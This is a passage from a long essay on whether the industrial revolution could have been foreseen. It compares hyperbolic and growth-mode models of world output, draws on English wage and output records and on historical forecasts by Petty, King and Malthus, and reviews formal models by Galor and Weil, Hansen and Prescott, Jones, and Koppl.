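The early data can't settle the question, so much of the argument is about which account is more plausible before anyone looks at the data. Christiano favours continuous acceleration with random shocks. He argues that a model with more parameters must spread its prior probability over more possible histories, so each particular version of it starts out less likely.

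The Bayesian information criterion, a rough rule for penalising complexity, divides the probability a model gives the data by the square root of the number of data points for each extra parameter. Hanson's models have eight parameters and Roodman's has four, so with 54 data points, Hanson's would have to give the data about 2,900 times the probability to score equally well. They might easily do so if their errors were independent. But Hanson reports that the largest errors are fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so errors at neighbouring points are far from independent. He also didn't specify how probable different errors are, so we can't tell whether his models reach that threshold.

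Christiano also thinks that random acceleration can produce apparent revolutions. He has fitted spliced curves to histories generated by random growth models, and says the results resemble the regional population records in Garfinkel's review. Spliced curves have extra parameters, so they can appear to fit well even when the underlying process has no breaks. He expects ten histories drawn from Roodman's model to look about as much like a sum of exponentials as the real one does.

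Garfinkel finds it hard to believe that one equation with fixed parameters covers economies that grew in such different ways. Nomadic foragers could not build up much capital, and human evolution may have driven a large part of their growth. Farming societies could grow by clearing land, breeding better crops and animals, and improving their methods with practice. They still depended on plants for energy and on wind and animals for transport, and organised research played almost no role. Growth also differs enormously between countries today for reasons that have little to do with population, and it can surge when a country removes an obstacle such as bad government. Early societies may have had many such obstacles.

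Christiano replies that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something caused them all to arise together. If they arose at different times, growth would speed up gradually. Garfinkel answers that historians generally think they arose within the same few centuries, and that some probably set off others. He admits that the causal explanations are never quite satisfying.

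Christiano and Garfinkel are closer on farming. Christiano accepts that there is a good reason in principle to expect a break there, because the food people grow can increase steadily while the food they find does not, so total growth changes once the amount they grow becomes large. For the industrial revolution, he thinks there are too many competing stories for any of them to be compelling. Garfinkel doesn't insist on clean exponentials. Among the alternatives to a hyperbola, he finds it most likely that growth within each era was messy but had a rough upper limit. He considers sudden change and noisy hyperbolic growth at least comparably plausible.

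Roodman objects that he has seen no simple theory of episodes, meaning a few equations in which the present state of the economy determines what happens next. Several economists have built models with two kinds of production that reproduce the industrial revolution. Day and Walter go further in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*. Their model of population, technology and social infrastructure can switch between phases or collapse, and they derive probabilities for each kind of history. Their model shows that a theory of episodes is possible, though generating realistic histories is much easier than forecasting the real one.

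Steady growth in the twentieth century is hard to reconcile with a single accelerating curve. Coefficient Giving reports the usual explanation from the curve's defenders, which is that the feedback loop between people and ideas broke from about 1880, when richer people began to have fewer children. This is reasonable, but it adds a change of regime at the end of the curve, which makes it harder to object in principle to one at the beginning.

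Christiano has proposed a way to compare the models. At hundred-year intervals, he would fit both to the data up to that date and use each to assign probabilities to growth over the next century. Each model's score would be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened. Confident but wrong forecasts lower the score heavily, and extra parameters don't help unless they improve the forecasts. He guesses that Roodman's type of model would win, despite its patterned errors.

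A defender of growth modes in the same exchange suggested a different question. If output last doubled in T years, what is the chance that it will grow more than eightfold in the next T years? He thought that growth modes would do better on this question because it is specifically about sudden acceleration. But the test has very few independent cases. In Roodman's figures, output grew more than eightfold in the next T years after 1500, 1700 and 1820, but all three cases count the same industrial revolution.

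Nobody appears to have published either comparison. Roodman's refits at 14 dates provide one side of Christiano's comparison, but Hanson's single check from 1900 gives point forecasts instead of probabilities. To run the comparison properly, someone would first have to specify the growth-mode model's random shocks and how often new modes appear. The defender of modes sketched a version with five parameters, which would remove much of the objection about complexity. The two models would still make similar forecasts for most centuries before 1700, because both predict slow growth then. The result would therefore depend mainly on how much probability each model gave to the acceleration of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and to the steadier growth that followed.

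## What did English records and observers show before the factories?

England and Wales had between five and six million people in 1700, about 1% of the world's population. If the annual population growth rate there had suddenly risen by one percentage point, the world rate would have risen by only one or two hundredths of a point, far too little to notice in the estimates. The change could still have been plain in England's own records, which are also much better. Manorial clerks wrote down wages from the thirteenth century, and parish clergy recorded baptisms and burials from 1538.

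### Plague, wages and productivity

Between 1270 and 1440, the amount an English building labourer could buy with a day's pay rose by 161%. Wages rose because repeated plagues had halved the population, leaving each survivor more land to work. They fell again when the population recovered, so the rise was not the start of sustained growth.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separate the effect of plague from the effect of better technology. (The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025.) Their simplest model has one equation:

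$$w_t = \phi + a_t - \alpha\,l_t$$

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, l is the logarithm of the number of workers, and a is the logarithm of productivity, or how much people can produce with given amounts of land, labour and equipment. The constant φ accounts for the fixed supply of land, and α measures how steeply wages fall as more workers share that land.

The Black Death of 1348 can be used to measure α because it killed about a third of the population for reasons that had little to do with the economy. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s and get an α of 0.70. They skip the 1350s because a law of 1351 capped wages at their old level. With this α, halving the number of workers raises wages by about 62% even if productivity stays the same. Only the part of a wage change that the number of workers doesn't explain counts as a change in productivity.

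By this measure, productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600. In 1630, England had almost exactly the same wages and population as in 1300. Then both began to rise together, which in this model requires productivity growth. The most likely start date for this growth is 1600, but the date is quite uncertain. The simple model gives a 60% probability that growth began before 1640 and 73% that it began before 1680.

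How much growth sped up depends on what else the model includes.

| Version of the model | Productivity growth per decade before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Steam engines burned coal, so producing energy no longer took large areas of land. This version treats that as a change in the structure of the economy rather than a rise in productivity. As a result, productivity growth around 1810 rises by a factor of 5 in one of the two versions with capital and 2.5 in the other, though both describe the same history. Bouscasse and colleagues assumed the 1810 break in every version and estimated only the earlier one.

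The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also imprecise. In the preferred version, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from −1% to 1% per decade. Kremer's world population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4% per decade, which is within that range, so the English evidence can't rule out the very slow early growth that a hyperbola requires.

Other assumptions affect the estimates less. If people worked more days a year after the Middle Ages, as the historians Humphries and Weisdorf estimate, growth is 3% per decade after 1600 and 6% after 1810. The economic historian Gregory Clark had earlier found that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute part of the difference between his findings and theirs to an error in his 2010 series, which created a false drop of about 22% in the 1540s.

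All of these estimates use data up to the 1860s, which nobody had in 1700. We can roughly estimate what a forecaster could have detected by comparing the rise in productivity with the size of ordinary shocks. In the simple model, productivity rose by 34% between 1600 and 1680. Lasting shocks had a standard deviation of about 3% per decade and temporary ones about 5%, so over eight decades chance alone would typically move productivity by about 11%. The actual rise was 2.7 times as large, which is decent evidence that something had changed. With shocks of the same size but growth of 2% per decade, as in the preferred version, the rise would have been only about 1.5 times as large as the typical movement from chance. Chance produces a rise like that fairly often, especially if the forecaster can choose the starting date.

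### Looking for breaks in the trend

In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015) estimated annual national output by adding up the output of farming, industry and services. Their series covers England until 1700 and Great Britain afterwards. They found that output per person doubled between 1270 and 1700.

Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, tested when the trend in these figures changed. They plotted the logarithm of output against time, so that constant percentage growth is a straight line, and let the line bend at certain dates. They counted a bend as a break in the trend if the estimated change in slope was large compared with its margin of error.

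| Measure | Early trend (per year) | Later trends (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 0.03% until 1663 | 0.84% to 1707, 0.27% to 1822, then 1.03% |
| Industrial output per person | 0.15% until 1663 | 0.63% to 1822, then 1.62% |
| Total output | −0.15% from 1352 to 1476 | 0.60% to 1781, then 2.04% |
| Total industrial output | −0.34% until 1446 | 0.67% to 1781, then 2.66% |

Output per person also jumped by 36% after the Black Death and stayed at the higher level, but its growth rate did not change. That jump and the burst of growth after 1663 account for most of the rise before 1700.

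A forecaster in 1700 who had the figures for output per person and extended the trend since 1663 would have expected it to grow 2.3-fold by 1800. On Crafts and Mills's trend lines, it grew by only about 36%, because growth slowed sharply after 1707. Someone checking the forecast in 1750 would have concluded that England's burst of growth was over.

The trend in total output would have given much better forecasts at first. Output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1477, so the obvious forecast in 1700 was that this rate would continue, and that would have been right for eighty years. In 1781, the same method would have predicted a 70% rise in output by 1870, but the later trend implies a sixfold rise. The growth rate more than tripled after three centuries without a lasting change.

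The dates are somewhat suspect because Crafts and Mills chose them by eye, starting from the historical account in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*. A stricter test tries every possible date and requires stronger evidence for the best one, since the best of several hundred dates will look impressive partly by luck. Crafts and Mills say the automatic methods for doing this don't suit their type of model. When Greasley and colleagues (2013) forced a series for 1270 to 2011 to have exactly two breaks, they got 1582 and 1853. Published dates for the first acceleration in output per person therefore differ by about eighty years, even though both studies use the same medieval and early modern figures.

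The trend lines would also look less certain under other assumptions. Crafts and Mills tried fitting a smooth curve, which lets the growth rate change gradually. Output per person varies so much from year to year that the margin of error on trend growth was about 0.8 percentage points. None of the differences between periods was then significant by the usual standards, and they could not rule out zero trend growth even in the nineteenth century. Crafts and Mills reject this result as too cautious, and they are surely right about the nineteenth century. But the same caution would have been reasonable for an observer in 1700, who had seen only forty years of the new trend.

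In Roodman's world model, every shock permanently changes the size of the economy. Crafts and Mills, by contrast, find that shocks to British output per person faded and the economy returned to its trend, except at the breaks. If they ignore the breaks in 1707 and 1822, the same test suggests that all shocks after 1663 were permanent. A few changes in trend can look like a long run of random shocks. The opposite mistake is also possible, because choosing breaks by eye makes it easier to find steady trends between them.

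### How the revolution stayed out of the totals

The industrial revolution is harder to see in British output than economic historians once thought. In *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962), Deane and Cole estimated that output per person grew by about 1.1% a year from 1780 to 1801 and 1.6% from 1801 to 1831. C. Knick Harley lowered the estimates for industry in 1982, and in 1985 Crafts cut the figures for output per person to about 0.35% and 0.5%. According to an EH.net retrospective on the book, the picture of growth in this period has changed significantly since it was published, though it still rests on Deane and Cole's work. The annual figures in *British economic growth and the business cycle, 1700–1850* broadly agree with the lower growth rates.

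A large part of the revision concerned how much weight to give cotton. Cotton output grew enormously, but in 1770 cotton made up only a few per cent of British industry, and industry was a minority of the economy. Measures that gave cotton too much weight therefore overstated the growth of the whole economy.

A new industry affects total growth slowly, even when the industry itself grows fast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it starts at 1% of output and grows by 10% a year, while everything else grows by 0.7%. At first the economy grows by about 0.8% a year. After twenty years the new industry is almost seven times its original size, but total growth is only 1.2%. After thirty years total growth is nearly 1.9%. Someone counting spindles would have noticed the new industry decades before it became noticeable in national output.

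The revision also made England look richer before the factories. Historians know output in the mid-nineteenth century fairly well and estimate earlier levels by working backwards from there. If growth after 1780 was slower than they had thought, output in 1780 must have been higher, and more of the growth must have come earlier. This makes the revolution less sudden, but also harder to see as it happened. In Crafts and Mills's series, the growth rate of output per person does not change between 1707 and 1822, a period that includes James Watt's steam engine and the first cotton mills.

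Workers would have noticed even less. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, although Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity was rising. They attribute the fall in wages to population growth, which put more workers on the same land. England had 6 million people in 1740 and almost 20 million in 1860. Friedrich Engels instead blamed capitalists for keeping the gains. An observer who judged progress by wages would have missed the start of the industrial revolution.

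### Bursts of growth that faded

The sociologist Jack Goldstone introduced the term "efflorescence" in the *Journal of World History* (2002) for a burst of growth in a pre-industrial society, when population, living standards and technology may rise together. *Dating the Great Divergence* (Goldstone 2021) gives seven examples, none of which led to an industrial revolution: Athens under Pericles, Rome in the second century, the Baghdad caliphate, Song China, medieval Europe in the age of cathedrals, Renaissance Italy and Holland in its Golden Age.

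Growth in Song China, from the tenth to the thirteenth centuries, is perhaps the easiest to mistake for the start of an industrial revolution. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that Chinese iron output rose about ninefold between 806 and 1078, to 125,000 tons a year. That would be well above British output in 1788, though other historians think there is too little evidence for such a figure. Broadberry (2020), replying to Goldstone in *Dating the Great Divergence*, uses estimates in which Chinese output per person rose in bursts under the Northern Song and Ming dynasties without a lasting upward trend, then fell heavily under the Qing.

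Holland offers the closest comparison with England because its accounts are so detailed.

| | Holland, 1540s to 1590s | England, 1650s to 1700s |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person | 0.9% a year | 0.8% a year |
| Population growth | 0.6% a year | −0.06% a year |
| Output per person in the following period | only 4% higher after two centuries | grew by 0.19% a year to the 1750s |

On these figures, Holland's burst of growth was the more promising. Its income grew slightly faster than England's later did, and did so while its population was rising rather than falling. Its economy also shifted toward services, which went from 48% of output in the 1540s to 65% in the 1560s, while farming fell from 21% to 14%. The shares then stayed roughly the same for two hundred years, and total output stopped growing after the 1640s. Noordegraaf and van Zanden, modern historians quoted by Goldstone,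 describe the economy of Holland's ports and industrial centres as declining rapidly by 1800.

The annual figures are not reliable enough for closer comparisons. *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* (2021) points out that Holland's output per person supposedly rose by 24.2% in 1547 alone. That is not credible, so any attempt to spot a burst of growth early has to use averages over decades.

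Goldstone's list lets us roughly estimate the false-alarm rate. In 1700, an observer who recognised that England was having a burst of growth could have looked back at seven others, none of which had become an industrial revolution. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for this situation, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives England a 1 in 9 chance of an industrial revolution. That is much higher than the roughly 1% per century we get from the average length of Hanson's growth modes, but the forecast is still that England's burst would probably fade.

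The list could make the odds of lasting growth look too high or too low. It contains only famous golden ages, so a complete count of failures would lower the odds. *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline* (Fouquet and Broadberry, 2015) compiles annual output per person for six European countries and finds many periods of growth before the nineteenth century that didn't last. But later bursts started from better technology, so they may have had a better chance of lasting than Athens did.

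A golden age somewhere in the world was very weak evidence that an industrial revolution was coming. Between 700 and 1700, at least one region on Goldstone's list was having a golden age in most centuries. If four centuries in five contained a golden age, and an industrial revolution always began with one, then seeing a golden age would multiply the odds of an industrial revolution by only 1.25.

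Broadberry thinks a careful observer could have recognised England's burst as different. After most bursts, he argues, income per person fell back to where it had started, as it did in Italy and Spain, but in Britain and the Netherlands it stayed level until the next burst. British incomes held up from the 1450s even though the population was growing again, and in the eighteenth century incomes and population rose together. He thinks the fading of these periods of decline, more than any faster growth, led to the industrial revolution. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, likewise treat growth in north-west Europe after 1700 as the continuation of a process that began in the fourteenth century.

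Goldstone disputes this kind of reading, arguing that the plateaus are not unusual because golden ages usually left some lasting gains. Almost all of England's growth in income per person between 1270 and 1750 came in two half-centuries, 1350–1400 and 1650–1700, and the population fell in both. Without them, income in 1750 would have been only 12% higher than in 1270. Broadberry answers that if most societies had kept their gains, world history would be a story of rising incomes rather than stagnation. He also notes that England's population fell by 1.32% a year during the first period of growth but by only 0.06% a year during the second, so falling population explains far less of the later rise.

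Broadberry seems to have the stronger argument about what happened, but his criterion would have been hard to use in 1700. His test for modern growth is that population and income per person rise together, which Holland passed in the sixteenth century and England only after 1700. Britain, the Netherlands and Japan had all kept their earlier gains in his data, with Japan reaching a plateau after its growth between 1450 and 1600. An observer using this sign would have picked all three, and one of them industrialised in the next hundred years. That is far better than one in nine, but historians noticed the sign only after they knew which country to study. Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, warns against such hindsight. He says that if China or India had industrialised first, people would credit their large, peaceful markets and blame Europe's wars for holding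 it back.

Observers may also need a very long time to tell whether a plateau will last. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that England's population responded so weakly to income that half of any rise in wages above their long-run level would remain after 116 years, or after 354 if days worked were constant. A society could therefore stay well off for a century after growth had stopped, because population was slow to catch up. Someone in 1700 would have had to wait until well into the eighteenth century to distinguish a permanent gain from one that was slowly disappearing.

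### Two forecasts from the late seventeenth century

Some people in England made numerical forecasts before 1700. William Petty, a physician and surveyor who helped found economic statistics, published *Another Essay in Political Arithmetick* in 1683. He multiplied London's yearly burials by 30 to get a population of 670,000. London paid about one-eleventh of the national tax, so he multiplied that population by 11 to estimate that England and Wales had 7.4 million people. He thought London's population was doubling every 40 years and the whole country's every 360.

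Petty saw that the two trends could not both continue. If they did, London would contain nearly the entire country's population by about 1840, leaving too few people elsewhere to grow the food. He concluded that the city must stop growing by 1800, when it would have about 5.4 million people, eight times as many as in 1682, and over 4 million would live elsewhere.

London had a little under 1 million people at the first census in 1801, so the forecast was more than five times too high. His doubling time did fit the past fairly well. Wrigley, whom Bouscasse and colleagues cite, estimates that London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, doubling about every 48 years. But London's growth then slowed long before the city reached the limit Petty had worked out. His total for England and Wales was closer to the census count of 8.9 million, but this was luck, because he had started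 with about two million too many people and expected growth that was much too slow.

Gregory King, a herald and statistician, began with far better numbers. His *Natural and Political Observations* of 1696 used tax records to put the population of England and Wales at 5.5 million, close to modern estimates. He believed it had taken 435 years to double, since about 1260. He expected the next doubling to take about 600 years, bringing the population to 11 million around 2300, and the one after that to take 1,200 or 1,300 years. By then, he thought, the country would be full, with less than two acres of land per person.

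| Population of England and Wales | King's forecast | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| 11 million | about 2300 | about 1815 |
| 22 million | 3500 or 3600 | about 1870 |

King therefore predicted the first doubling nearly five centuries too late and the second more than sixteen centuries too late. He also wrongly expected doubling times to lengthen, whereas under hyperbolic growth they shorten. He reasoned, sensibly, that the supply of land was fixed.

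His forecast depended heavily on his assumptions about plagues and wars. He calculated that births exceeded deaths by 20,000 in an ordinary year, then subtracted 11,000 a year for plagues, wars, deaths at sea and emigration, which left 9,000. If the percentage growth rate stayed constant, an initial increase of 9,000 a year would double the population by about 2119, and one of 20,000 would double it by about 1886. England had no great plague after 1665, so the 20,000 figure was the better guide. But even a forecaster who knew there would be no more disasters would have predicted the doubling seventy years too late, because the ordinary growth rate itself rose.

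### What the classical economists expected

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, when the industrial revolution had already begun by the usual dating. He wrote that England's yearly output was certainly much greater than at the restoration of Charles II in 1660, but that the change was so gradual that people living through it often believed the country was in decline. Hardly five years went by, he noted, without some pamphlet claiming that trade and farming were in ruins. People even disagreed about whether the population was growing or shrinking. Richard Price, a minister and expert on life insurance, argued around 1780 that England had lost about a quarter of its people since 1688, when it had in fact gained well over a million.

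Smith repeated the common view that Great Britain's population would take at least 500 years to double, but England's doubled in about sixty. He also thought that a country's soil, climate, laws and position limited how far it could grow, and that wages and profits would be low once it reached that limit. He suspected that China had been in this condition for centuries.

Thomas Malthus put numbers on a similar limit in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He assumed that Britain had 7 million people and that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years. He thought farmers could at best add enough food for another 7 million people every 25 years. After a century there would be food for 35 million people, but an unchecked population would have reached 112 million. He concluded that the shortage of food would hold the population down through poverty and disease.

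Great Britain did have about 36 million people a century later, but by chance rather than because Malthus forecast well. He meant the figure as a generous upper limit, his starting population was too low, and by 1898 Britain imported much of its food. More importantly, those 36 million were far richer than the people of 1798, while his theory implied that they should be about as poor.

David Ricardo explained the limit most clearly in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He argued that as population grows, farmers have to use worse land, so food takes more work to produce. Employers must then pay higher wages to keep workers fed, which lowers profits until nobody has a reason to invest. Ricardo expected machinery to delay this outcome repeatedly, but not to remove the limit.

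Ricardo wrote this in a country full of steam engines and cotton mills, but slow income growth gave him little reason to change his mind. Crafts and Mills estimate that output per person had been growing by only 0.27% a year for more than a century, and that the lasting acceleration came five years after his book appeared.

E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), defends the classical economists on different grounds. He thinks they understood their own economy well. Food, cloth, timber and most energy came from plants, so every kind of production competed for the same land, and this limited growth. They failed to foresee how far coal would free production from the land. In Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred model, a 1% increase in land raises output by 0.54% before the industrial revolution but by only 0.29% in 1860. A forecaster who treated the earlier figure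 as fixed, as Ricardo in effect did, could still have expected growth to reach a limit even with perfect wage and population records.

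## Could the causes build up without showing in output?

Ricardo could not have told from wages and population how far coal would replace land. Several economists have built formal models in which some variable other than output also changes slowly for centuries, and living standards respond only after it passes a threshold. A forecaster who believed one of these models would have paid less attention to output and tried to measure that variable. But the variable differs from model to model, and in some models nothing builds up until a lucky event.

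### When schooling starts to pay

In Galor and Weil's theory, the variable to watch is the pace of technological change. They start from economist Theodore Schultz's argument about farming. When methods stay the same for generations, children learn what they need by watching their parents, and formal schooling is worth little. But parents' knowledge goes out of date when methods change quickly, and people who can judge new methods have an advantage. The value of schooling therefore depends on how fast technology is changing, not on how advanced it is.

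In the model, parents choose how many children to have and how much to educate each one. They start educating them when

$$\frac{h_e(0,g)}{h(0,g)} > \frac{\tau^e}{\tau^q}$$

Here g is the rate of technological progress, h(0, g) is the human capital (roughly, the earning power) of an uneducated child, and h_e(0, g) is how much the first unit of education adds to it. On the right, τ^q is the time it takes to raise an uneducated child, and τ^e is the extra time a unit of education takes. If that unit adds 20% to the time, parents choose it only if it adds more than 20% to the child's human capital. Faster progress makes education more useful and old skills less useful, which raises the left side. Below a certain rate of progress, ĝ, parents choose no education.

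As in Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, so the rate of technological progress, g, rises slowly with population while income stays flat. Once g passes the threshold ĝ, parents start educating their children. Those children improve technology faster, which makes education even more valuable. Income then keeps rising, and families eventually have fewer children.

A forecaster could have made a rough estimate of g from good population counts, because population grows in proportion to technology while income is flat. But they could not have measured the threshold ĝ, which depends on how useful schooling would be at a pace of change nobody had lived through. Galor and Weil don't estimate it either, since their model is qualitative. Someone who saw growth rise from 0.1% to 0.2% a year would not have known whether the threshold was 0.25% or 1%.

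The theory also gives chance some role. For a middle range of population sizes, the model has two stable outcomes, one with slow progress and no schooling, the other with fast progress and a lot of schooling. An economy in the slow outcome stays there unless something pushes education past a tipping point. Two countries with identical records of population and output could therefore have very different futures. The slow outcome disappears only when population gets large enough, and then no push is needed.

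The European record partly fits this account. Galor and Weil report that western Europe's total output grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and by 0.6% from 1700 to 1820. Population growth took up about two-thirds of the increase in both periods, so faster progress did appear first as more people. But most of the rise in schooling came well after the first cotton mills. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years at school, compared with 5.2 years for those born in the mid-1850s and 9.1 for those born around 1900. Education may help explain why growth continued, but it would have been a poor early sign.

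### A technology that nobody uses yet

In Galor and Weil's economy, population growth rises slowly before the threshold, so the totals give some warning. The economy in Hansen and Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (1998) gives none. (Gary Hansen is a different economist from Robin Hanson, who proposed the growth modes.) This second economy has two ways of making the same product. The "Malthus" technology resembles a family farm and uses land, labour and capital. The "Solow" technology, named after the growth theorist Robert Solow, resembles a factory and needs no land. Both improve over time whether or not anyone uses them.

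At first the factory technology is so unproductive that nobody could run it at a profit. It becomes worth adopting when

$$\gamma_S^{\,t} > \left(\frac{r}{\theta}\right)^{\theta}\left(\frac{w}{1-\theta}\right)^{1-\theta}$$

The left side is the productivity of the factory technology after t generations, which grows by a factor of γ_S each generation. The right side is the productivity the technology needs to break even, given the wage w, the cost of renting capital r, and capital's share of factory costs θ. As long as everyone farms, better farming increases the population but doesn't change wages or the cost of capital, so the right side stays constant. The left side keeps growing and must eventually exceed it.

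Hansen and Prescott use 35-year generations. They set the rate of improvement in farm technology to match English growth before 1800, and the rate in factory technology to match growth in industrial countries after the Second World War. Farm technology improves by 3.2% per generation, enough for population to grow by 0.3% a year at a constant income. Factory technology improves by 51.8% per generation, or about 1.2% a year. The table shows what these values imply for the years before anyone builds a factory.

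| Years before adoption | Factory productivity (share of break-even level) | Output growth per year | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 12% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 105 | 29% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 70 | 43% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 35 | 66% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.3% | 0 |

Before adoption begins, output is exactly what it would be if the factory technology did not exist. Any pattern in output is therefore equally likely with or without the technology (a likelihood ratio of 1), so even perfect output data could not show whether it exists. Once adoption begins, the old technology's share of labour and capital falls below 1% within three generations.

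The warning would have come from the cost of making goods the new way compared with the old. This is much easier to imagine measuring than ĝ, because an inventor with a prototype could work it out from local wages and prices. Factory productivity doubles every 58 years in this model, so an estimate wrong by a factor of two would move the predicted date by only 58 years, while the hyperbolas fitted to output before 1700 missed by at least 500 years. But the forecaster would also have needed to know how fast the technology was improving and which of the day's many unprofitable inventions to follow.

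The price of land depends on the rents that buyers expect, so land prices in 1700 could have signaled industrialization only if buyers already expected it. In the United States, farmland was worth 88% of a year's output in 1870 and 9% in 1990. Buyers in Hansen and Prescott's model in effect know that factories are coming, because the model's land prices are calculated to be consistent with all future rents.

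The model's weak point is its assumption that a technology improves steadily while nobody uses it. The assumed rate of 1.2% a year comes from modern economies with engineers and research laboratories. Extending it back to the year 1 makes factory technology about two billion times less productive than it was at adoption, and it is hard to say what that could mean. Hansen and Prescott prove that the transition is inevitable, but only by assuming this improvement. They accept that bad policy could hold back factory technology and so affect when, or even whether, an industrial revolution happens. They suggest that policy may be why it started in England instead of China, where the stock of useful knowledge may have been larger.

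### Jones's simulated history

*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999; journal version 2001) gives institutions a more definite role. In Jones's model, the number of new ideas depends on how many people look for them and how many ideas already exist. The number of people looking depends on the share of output that goes to inventors through patents, prizes, patrons or other rewards. Jones treats this share as a measure of how well a society's institutions support innovation.

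He then works backwards from Kremer's population estimates. For each interval, he finds the inventors' share that makes the simulated population match the next estimate. If the simulated population would overshoot the estimate even with no new ideas, he sets the share to zero and also lowers productivity, as a war or famine might. He has to assume a value for the twentieth century, and picks 5%. Some of the results are below, with income in 1990 dollars.

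| Year | Stock of ideas (1500 = 100) | Income per person | Inventors' share of output over the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 78 | $326 | 0.7% |
| 1500 | 100 | $360 | 0.4% |
| 1600 | 126 | $322 | 0 |
| 1700 | 126 | $402 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | 194 | $559 | 0.4% |
| 1900 | 262 | $603 | 5% (assumed) |
| 2000 | 1,717 | $3,116 | |

A forecaster in 1700 who could measure the stock of ideas would have found, on these figures, that it had not grown for a century, yet it was about to grow by 55% in the next. Measuring institutions would have helped no more. The inventors' share was almost as high in the eleventh century as in the eighteenth, but after the eleventh it dropped to zero for four hundred years. It also fell by half in the nineteenth century, when railways and factories were spreading.

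Jones infers both ideas and institutions from population, so these numbers are not independent evidence about either. His table shows no new ideas in the seventeenth century because world population grew slowly then, not because a count of inventions found none. His model can help explain the population record, but it can't provide an early sign of the industrial revolution that the record lacks.

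Jones uses his simulation to estimate how much each cause mattered. He calculates that people produced about 110,000 times as many ideas per year in the twentieth century as in the period that begins in 25,000 BC. Larger population accounts for a factor of 108, old ideas making new ones easier to find for a factor of about 4, and better institutions for the remaining factor of 245. When he reruns the simulation with the inventors' share held at its nineteenth-century level, an industrial revolution still happens, but more than 300 years later.

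Jones uses "the Industrial Revolution" to mean the whole rise in living standards that culminated in the twentieth century, and the improvement he removes is the one after 1900. His experiment therefore gives little evidence about why British growth sped up around 1800. Even with shocks chosen to fit every population figure, the model's growth in income per person peaks around 2125, whereas actual growth peaked in the 1960s. The model uses all the data up to 1990 and is still off by more than a century, so its 300-year delay looks like a very rough estimate.

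### Bound to happen, or lucky?

Jones describes his own answer as somewhere in between. Some industrial revolution was bound to happen in his model, but not at any particular time. Even the first half of this depends on a condition:

$$\frac{\lambda\sigma}{1-\phi} > 1-\beta$$

The left side measures how strongly extra people raise technology in the long run. It depends on how much more a larger group of researchers discovers (λ), how useful ideas are in production (σ), and how much old ideas help people find new ones (φ). The right side is land's share of output, which measures how much crowding lowers income per person. If the condition fails, technology and population still grow, but income per person never takes off.

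With Jones's values, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1/3, so the condition holds. But it fails with the φ that Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply for modern research.

This condition holds exactly when Kremer's scale exponent, B, is above zero. Jones's values imply a B of about 0.58, close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimates from output. So in this family of models, an industrial revolution was inevitable if and only if early growth was hyperbolic, and the data before 1700 do not settle whether it was. The causes would also have raised growth as they built up. If B was 0.58, growth was speeding up all along, although wars, plagues and bad data could easily have hidden it.

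In other models, an industrial revolution depends on an outside cause. Jones notes that a 1998 model by Robert Lucas produces one only if something from outside raises the return on education and skills. He thinks theorists may dislike this, but that historians, who stress changes such as the growth of property rights and science, may find it entirely appropriate. A model by Becker, Murphy and Tamura has two stable outcomes, one poor and one rich, and Roodman points out that luck helps decide which one a society ends up in. If a model like this is right, a forecaster in 1700 could have found no warning in the economy, however good the data, and would have had to predict the lucky event itself.

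Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, argue for the opposite view, that no special cause was needed. In their model, people tinker with existing goods and sometimes combine them into new ones, as when someone put an engine on a glider and made an aeroplane. If M is the number of types of goods, the number of new ones in each period is

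$$M_{t+1} - M_t = P\sum_{i=1}^{4}\alpha_i\binom{M_t}{i}$$

The bracketed term is the number of ways to choose i goods out of M, and P times α_i is the chance that a given combination produces something worth having. Fifty goods can form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 sets of three and 230,300 sets of four. A hundred goods can form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and over 3.9 million sets of four. Doubling the number of goods from 50 to 100 multiplies the number of sets of four by about 17.

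If most inventions came from sets of four, the variety of goods would grow hyperbolically with a B of about 3, which is far more abrupt than anything estimated for output. Starting 2,000 years before the explosion, variety would grow by only 26% in the first thousand years and take 1,750 years to double. Someone with the right theory would have wanted to count types of goods, but nobody kept such a count. Even if they had, people could disagree about whether two ploughs are one type or two, and those disagreements would have obscured an increase of a quarter over a thousand years.

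Koppl and colleagues conclude that a take-off was certain to happen eventually, but that its happening in England around 1800 was largely an accident. They consider the objection that rulers often stifled invention. For example, in the Roman novel *Satyricon*, a craftsman shows the emperor an unbreakable glass cup, and the emperor has him killed for fear that it will make gold worthless. Koppl and colleagues reply that such behaviour only lowers P, and that any P above zero eventually leads to a take-off.

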